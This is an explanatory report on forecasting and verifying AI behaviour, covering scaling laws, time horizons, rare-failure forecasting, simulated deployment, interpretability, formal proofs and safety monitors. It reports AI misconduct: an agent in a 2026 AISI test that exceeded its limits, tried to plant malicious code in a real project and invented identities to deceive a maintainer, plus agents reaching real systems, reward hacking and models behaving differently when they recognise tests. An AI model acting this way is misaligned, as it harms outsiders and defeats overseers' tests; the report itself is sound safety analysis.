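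The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know about it, and nobody had applied it to this kind of entanglement. A specialist in Mandel's work might have foreseen the result. Krenn had assumed a limit of nine but had never written it into the program, so there was nothing to fix. He and his colleagues worked out the general principle by hand and found a connection with graph theory, the mathematics of networks, which they used to predict new effects. Other groups have since observed some of these.

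Krenn's program and Feldt's aircraft simulator both gave results that seemed too good to be true. The researchers had to investigate to learn that Krenn's result was a real discovery and Feldt's came from a bug. Sometimes the check is simple. Babak Hodjat's team suspected a mistake when they evolved a program that seemed to have too few rules to do its job, so they tested it on every possible case and found it was always right.

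A system can also find a real solution that is unacceptable. Researchers trained a system to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did this partly with coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to do it again. Any of the physicists could have said beforehand that the coils were unsuitable, but nobody had included this in the objective. The team removed those coils from the system's control and successfully retrained it.

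### Agents in 2026

More recent surprises have involved agents built on language models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several agents to break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do.

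AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, used this access to try to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The agent created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that the behaviour was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

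Anyone who had read about the hide-and-seek players or the evolved radio would have expected a persistent search to use whatever it could reach, including the internet. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. But it would have been much harder to predict that an agent would invent several people and use them to deceive a maintainer.

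Unlike the anecdotes, this incident comes with a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 percent. The other run was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates apply only to this task under these conditions, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

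In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended limits. This may have contributed to the behaviour, but AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had the information it needed to solve the task properly.

Another possibility is that the model thought the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often concluded in its written reasoning that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

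These results make it less likely that the attacks were an honest mistake. They don't rule it out for every run, because a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what guides its actions during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models, so the problem is not unique to Mythos 5, though it was especially prominent there.

AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, and is adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also recommends designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. That recommendation resembles Ofria's final fix more than his earlier ones, because it doesn't depend on anticipating the next trick.

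OpenAI and Anthropic have also published reports of unauthorised actions by their own agents. Like the stories in the collections, these reports can't give a rate unless we also know how often agents did similar work without trouble. Anthropic tried to search more systematically after finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the models were being tested and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

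An initial scan of about 141,000 records found three such incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, used an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had its Claude model review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Most of the 481 million records showed no sign of internet access, so dividing four by that total would badly understate the risk for agents that have it. Anthropic was also looking for a kind of misbehaviour it already knew about, so it could have missed surprises of a different kind.

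## What can be forecast about a learned system before it is used?

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how capable it will be, which tasks it will fail and how often it will misbehave. They can forecast its average error surprisingly well, sometimes before they have finished training it. Forecasts of particular abilities are much less reliable, and researchers have only recently begun to test forecasts of particular kinds of misbehaviour.

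### Average error

During its initial training, a language model processes a huge amount of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave a probability of p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln(p), which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training lowers the average error over all tokens, which researchers call the loss.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this average error to the model's size, its data or the computing power that went into training it. For computing power, the usual form is:

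loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the amount of computation. E is the irreducible error, which no amount of computation can remove because nobody can predict every next word. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible error. Researchers find a and b by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an exponent b of about 0.05, though their formula left out E. With that exponent, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and halving that error takes about a million times as much computation.

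Suppose that E is 1.7, a is 1.6, and the smallest training run uses 1 unit of computation:

| Computation | Reducible error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 2.97 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 2.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 2.50 |

A developer could do only the first three runs, fit the curve to their losses, and use it to predict the last two, but this is less reliable than it looks. A formula without E, 3.30 × C^(−0.0228), matches the first three losses to within about 0.005 but predicts 2.41 for the largest run instead of 2.50. That difference is about as large as the improvement from another tenfold increase in computation.

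OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI fitted a curve to the final losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The curve correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code excluded from the training data. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems of various difficulties. Those forecasts were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

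Loss forecasts have continued to work, as the 2026 paper on rigour in AI noted, but they now cover less of what makes a model good. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that more computing power for initial training still improves models, but improvements increasingly come from techniques applied afterwards, such as refining a model for specific tasks and letting it work through intermediate steps before it answers. A curve fitted to the initial training doesn't forecast what those techniques will add.

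Scores on particular tasks are also much less regular than the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published attempts to extend scaling laws to these scores and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases.

### Which abilities will appear?

A model can gain an ability without a visible change in its loss, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem. If the probability a model gives the right answers rises from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, its loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but its overall loss falls by only 0.000046, which is too little to see on a scaling curve.

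*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model has to get all of them right, and that its errors are independent:

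| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50 to 80 percent still fails most tasks that require ten correct steps, but at 99 percent it completes about nine in ten. The same thing happens if an examiner puts ten simple additions into one question and gives a mark only if all of them are right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) calls combining questions in this way amalgamation, and points out that it makes the question harder without requiring any better arithmetic.

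Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

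This is a convincing explanation of many of the jumps, and it suggests a practical method of forecasting the accuracy of each step and calculating the accuracy on the whole task from that. But a working program needs all ten steps to be right, so the move from 35 to 90 percent is a real change in what the model is good for, whatever the shape of the curve for single steps. The calculation also needs a forecast of the accuracy on each step, and it assumes that errors are independent. But an agent that checks its work may recover from a mistake, and one that misreads the task at the start may get every later step wrong.

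*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. Multiple-choice scores are difficult to forecast for another reason, which is that we have to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30 percent answers correctly if no other option gets more than 25 percent, but wrongly if one of them gets 40.

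Sometimes a trend reverses. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds at the time. Earlier models did worse as they got larger, because they judged the bet by how it turned out. GPT-4 got nearly everything right. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted that it would fail, and a different scoring method would not obviously have helped.

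### Time horizons

Another approach is to skip the loss and extend the trend in what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation: METR runs a model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

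chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is h, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. If k were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can be left alone for 27 hours.

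In METR's latest figures, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That rate is a tenfold increase in a year, so extending the trend gives about 270 hours by November 2027. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled only about every 7 months (METR, 2026), and at that rate it would reach about 89 hours by the same date. The forecast therefore differs by a factor of three depending on which period the forecaster extends.

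In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast of this kind for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated a new model at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. So far METR's figure is 27 hours, which is closer to the original forecast. The comparison isn't quite fair, since METR has changed the tasks and the year is not over. But the estimate that prompted the revision was a weak reason for such a large change, because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

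The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The human times are uncertain because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and had estimated the rest.

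It is also unclear whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for a machine by the same amount. Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in the length of tasks that systems can complete may therefore reflect a range in which longer tasks are barely harder.

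METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios don't mean much, because this is one commentator's calculation and it compares different collections of tasks. But they are far too large to be noise, and OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks its staff assign than on METR's original ones.

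METR has added some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models are improving on these tasks too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent model reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

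### Success on a single task

A time horizon, like a loss, summarizes performance over many tasks. Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, and they point out that an average helps little with this. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8 percent on a well-known mathematics competition, but a forecast based on that score would be the same for the easiest problem as for the hardest.

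Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or working out what other people believe. Each rubric's scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. The researchers also recorded how hard each answer was to guess and ran 15 models on the questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to predict from the ratings whether it would answer correctly.

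For example, if a model's scores on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. This comparison also explains why the model is likely to fail, which a black-box forecast would not.

Accuracy here means how often the program would give a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average score for every question. The program scored 0.84 on questions like those it had trained on, 0.81 on kinds of task it had not seen, and 0.75 on entirely new tests. Its probabilities were also close to the model's actual success rates. When it gave a 70 percent chance, the model succeeded about 70 percent of the time, though the match was somewhat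 less close on new tests.

A large language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions did equally well on familiar questions, but its performance dropped much more on new tests. The 18 ratings seem to capture something about difficulty that applies across tests, while the fine-tuned model probably relied partly on quirks of the tests it was trained on.

On new tests, the forecasts lost the most accuracy for models that reason step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. These were the most capable models in the study, and the ones for which developers most need forecasts. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions, and think wider coverage would fix it. This is plausible, but the models are now old, and the questions resemble exam questions more than the long tasks that agents carry out. The method also predicts only whether an answer will be right,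 not what a model will do when it goes wrong, which matters more if the model is controlling something.

### Rare failures

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. If each request had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a thousand tests would almost certainly produce none, but a million requests would have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

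A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a request will produce a harmful answer, which gives more information than recording only whether it did. Some requests were much more likely than others to produce one, and the researchers studied how the probability for the worst request grows as the number of requests increases.

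Suppose that the worst of 100 requests has a chance of 10^(−6), or one in a million, of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two-thirds. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
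| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that also deals with events such as the worst flood in a century. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten worst requests in each test set.

Researchers tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. The method fits a line to the worst requests in a sample, meaning those most likely to get the instructions. When it used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all the set-ups tested, the figure was 72 percent. A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the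 requests, underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line-based method.

An error of a factor of ten is large by most standards, since it is the difference between a 1 percent chance and a 10 percent chance. But a forecast with that error may still be good enough to decide whether to release a model or fix it first, especially when the alternative is a test that finds no failures.

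Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model given various job descriptions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does.

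The largest extrapolation was by a factor of a thousand, far smaller than the gap between a test and billions of real requests. The method also assumes that requests in use resemble those in the test. Someone seeking dangerous instructions will change tactics after a refusal, a behavior Jones and colleagues did not study.

### Rehearsing a release

One way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method for doing this. The researchers take conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the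 use of a tool. After the release, the same grader measures how often each kind occurs in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses this method alongside its other checks.

The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results, although they had updated their procedure after the model's release. They also applied the method retroactively to three earlier models. In total, they used about 1.3 million conversations.

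The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. That test is deliberately full of difficult prompts, so it was unlikely to give realistic rates.

For GPT-5.4, a much cruder forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, so the cruder forecast was already accurate for those. Of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer for 8. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and the test is done mostly to find that out.

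The biggest error concerned a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. Differences between the old and new conversations alone would not have made any forecast wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The large errors came mostly from the simulation itself, for example because tools such as web search did not behave as they do in the real product. This is partly encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

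The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour nobody had listed. They report that their search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This finding was retrospective, so they knew there was something to find.

The main study covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations without file attachments, and only one reply at a time. An agent that works for hours in a computer network, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, is much harder to simulate in advance, because each action changes what it encounters next. The researchers have had some success simulating the tools that agents use. Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with public collections of conversations, but OpenAI warns that these are older and may leave out sensitive subjects that people raise in private.

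### Forecasts from the inside

All of these methods rely only on the model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a learned system's behaviour from its internal workings, might let developers forecast behaviour that no test has yet produced.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, tried to forecast how training data would change a model's character. They began with three traits: evil, sycophancy (flattering the user instead of being honest), and making up facts. For each one they gave a model opposite instructions, for example to be evil and to be helpful, and recorded the activity inside the network as it answered the same questions. This activity is a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for the answers that showed the trait, did the same for those that did not, and subtracted:

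persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result is a direction, and the researchers can measure how far along it any other activity lies. To check a set of training examples, they compared the model's activity for the answers in the set with its activity for answers it would have written itself. If the activity for the set's answers lay further along the "evil" direction, they predicted that training on them would make the model more evil.

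These predictions matched the actual changes after fine-tuning quite closely. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the method also flagged examples that another language model had checked and judged harmless. For instance, requests for romantic role-play tended to make the model more sycophantic, which a developer would probably not have guessed from reading the conversations alone.

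The method takes account of the particular model that will learn from the data, unlike someone who only reads the data. The choice of model mattered in the subliminal learning experiments. But researchers have to name a trait before they can use the method to look for it. Those who had not thought to check for evil would have been just as surprised by what training on insecure code did to GPT-4o. The experiments with this method also used two fairly small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

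Circuit tracing is a way to study single outputs rather than a model's general character. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable imitation, made of features that tend to stand for recognisable things such as "Texas" or "a word that rhymes with this one". They then traced how the features influenced one another in producing an answer.

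In one example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Someone watching the features could have predicted the last word of the line before the model wrote the first.

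This is an exact prediction of a learned system's output, made without running the system to the end. But it reaches only a few words ahead and requires running the model on the prompt. Anthropic's researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt took a few hours to understand. At that speed, nobody could use it to check what a model will do across a million conversations. The method has been more useful for explaining an output afterward, or for testing an explanation by changing a feature and seeing what happens.

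### When a model recognises the test

Better tools for looking inside models would be especially valuable now because behavioural tests are becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

The toy robot's success rate was a good forecast only while later runs resembled the trials. A model that can distinguish tests from real use breaks this condition, even if the tasks are identical in every way the tester cares about. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. The tests will show misbehaviour in 0.4 percent of cases, a fifth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 2 percent.

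A model can also look worse in a test than in use if it takes less care when it thinks nobody involved is real, as Mythos 5 may have done. A tester who knows only that the model suspected it was being tested can't tell which way to correct the result.

Simulating use with real conversations helps, because they contain few clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5-series models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than in OpenAI's traditional tests. This method works for the kinds of conversation people already have. It is less useful for testing whether a model would help with a serious attack or try to escape human control, because such situations are rare in ordinary use and testers usually have to invent them.

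Interpretability offers another check. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found and suppressed internal patterns connected with recognising tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The original results had therefore been somewhat too favourable, but the new rates were not necessarily accurate either, because suppressing a pattern may disturb other things in the network.

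## Can a system be guaranteed safe or correct without being predicted?

Developers who can't predict what a system will do may still be able to check its output before anyone relies on it. Checking is often much easier than predicting. Few people can say offhand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051, but anyone who sees the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it in a minute, without knowing how it was found or having predicted it.

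### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. Nobody could have predicted those lines, because anyone able to do so would already have had the proof.

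A day later, Lean's users certified that the proof was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

1. The statement is right. Lean's main mathematical library already contained the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that experts had vetted.
2. The files compile without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
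3. The theorem at the end of the files is exactly the library's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid, according to several checking programs written in different programming languages.

The fourth check depends on a program called a kernel, which rejects any step of a Lean proof that doesn't follow from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on and found no errors. The only assumptions were Lean's three standard axioms.

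It doesn't matter whether the steps came from an expert, a chatbot or a random number generator. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that nobody needs to trust a language model's proposed proof, because the kernel will reject it if it is wrong. People do have to trust the kernel, but that is much easier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof. For two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, there is also a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

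People were certain that the proof was correct well before they understood it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them in full, and relies on the Lean files for the rest. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted that version too.

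No computer can check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Alpöge's files also prove a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, and he could not rely on the library's wording for that one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause. Two of them use "less than", which excludes some zeros of these functions, and would have been false with "less than or equal to". A person therefore has to read about twenty lines very carefully, which is possible, while reading 17 million is not.

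Most tasks lack such an exact statement. Nobody has written a formula for a helpful reply or a fair decision. Even an exact statement can omit part of what the task requires. For example, someone could prove that a file-compression program always restores the original file on decompression, but this is also true of a program that leaves every file unchanged.

Other tasks can be stated exactly, but their answers can't be checked quickly. "This is the best move" has a precise meaning in chess, but confirming it may take as much searching as finding the move did. The only trustworthy way to check whether a new drug is safe may be a trial that lasts years.

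### Approving a design without knowing its actions

If people can't check each of a system's outputs, they have to decide whether to trust the system itself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes from the imitation argument that, except in domains simple enough for perfect play, whoever approves the design of a more capable agent must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, what its internal state will be, or what it will do.

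Arbital adds that the agent's actions should appear only "inside quantifiers", which are phrases such as "for every". The guarantee that every route from the toy robot's planner avoids the occupied squares has this form, since it covers all the routes without specifying any of them.

Deep Blue's programmers could rely on the criterion they had written, but a trained network has no such criterion to inspect, so whoever approves it needs another basis for approving it. One possibility is a proof about the network itself that covers every input in some range.

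### Proofs about the network

The early test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

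Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and speeds vary continuously, so any number of tests leaves gaps between the tested points. Katz and colleagues used their algorithm to close some of these gaps. For all 42 networks they checked, they proved that the network never reports that no turn is needed when another aircraft is directly ahead and its distance and the speeds are within certain ranges.

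The researchers proved one property, about a slow, distant aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. In another check they found an input for which a network gave different advice from the table, a fault that engineers had already seen in simulations and planned to fix by retraining. A third property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and that the property was wrong. None of these proofs shows that the aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how they move after receiving the advice.

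Current tools mostly work by calculating limits on what a network can output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one unit calculates x₁ + x₂ while another calculates x₁ − x₂. Each result lies between −2 and 2. If the next unit adds the two results, a crude method gives a range of −4 to 4 for the total. The true range is −2 to 2, because x₂ cancels out, leaving 2x₁.

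The crude limits are always correct, but they are too wide to prove that the total never exceeds 3. A tool can then split the problem into two cases. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, the first result is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the total is at most 3. When x₂ is between −1 and 0, the first result is at most 1 and the second at most 2, so the total is again at most 3, which completes the proof. Tools also track how the results depend on each other, which gives tighter limits and reduces the need for splitting. In the worst case, the number of pieces still grows exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

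*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool in this annual competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which had once taken days. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

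This is impressive progress, but many of the proofs cover very little. A typical one shows that a network will give a photograph the same label if no pixel's brightness changes by more than a tiny amount, and it applies only to that photograph. One set of problems concerns camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Larger changes are harder to cover, even for networks trained to make proofs easier. One such network correctly labelled 84 percent of a standard collection of small colour images. For 66 percent of the collection, a tool could also prove that changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range wouldn't alter the correct label. Another network of the same design labelled 57 percent correctly, with proofs covering changes of up to 8/255 for 35 percent.

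Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most tools also treat arithmetic as exact, while real networks round off at every step, so a result very close to a limit may not hold on an actual computer. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as the Lean kernel does.

Verifiers are still far from being able to handle chatbots. The transformers in the competition's vision problems had about 70,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Trying every prompt is no more practical than trying every picture. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that verifiers need sets of inputs with a structure they can exploit. A range of distances, as used for aircraft, has such a structure, but the set of all ways to ask for help with a crime does not.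 Even if it did, somebody would still have to define a harmful answer.

### A simple part that limits the learned part

Engineers can avoid proving anything about the network if they put a simpler component between it and the world. This component checks each action the network outputs against a written condition, and replaces any action that fails with one the engineers know to be safe. The toy robot's bumper switch is a crude version of this.

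Suppose a learned system drives a car at 20 metres a second, and that the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres a second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 400 / 10 = 40 metres

A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres in the half second its emergency brakes take to respond. If it then needs less than 40 metres to stop, a monitor that applies the brakes when the clear road ahead shrinks to 50 metres will stop it before it hits a stationary obstacle. The calculation doesn't involve the network driving the car, so the guarantee holds however strangely the network drives, provided it can't override the monitor or exceed 20 metres a second.

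The guarantee depends on the brakes and on the measurement of the clear road. On ice, where the car might slow by only 1 metre a second every second, it would need 210 metres to stop. If another neural network estimates the distance from camera pictures, the guarantee also depends on a network that the engineers cannot fully predict. The system needs a safe action to fall back on, too. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

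This approach works best when the forbidden outcome is easy to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and machines that provably reject logins without the right credentials. They also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. Safeguards can also fail because someone configures them wrongly, as happened with the block on internet access in Anthropic's tests, where the agents reached real systems.

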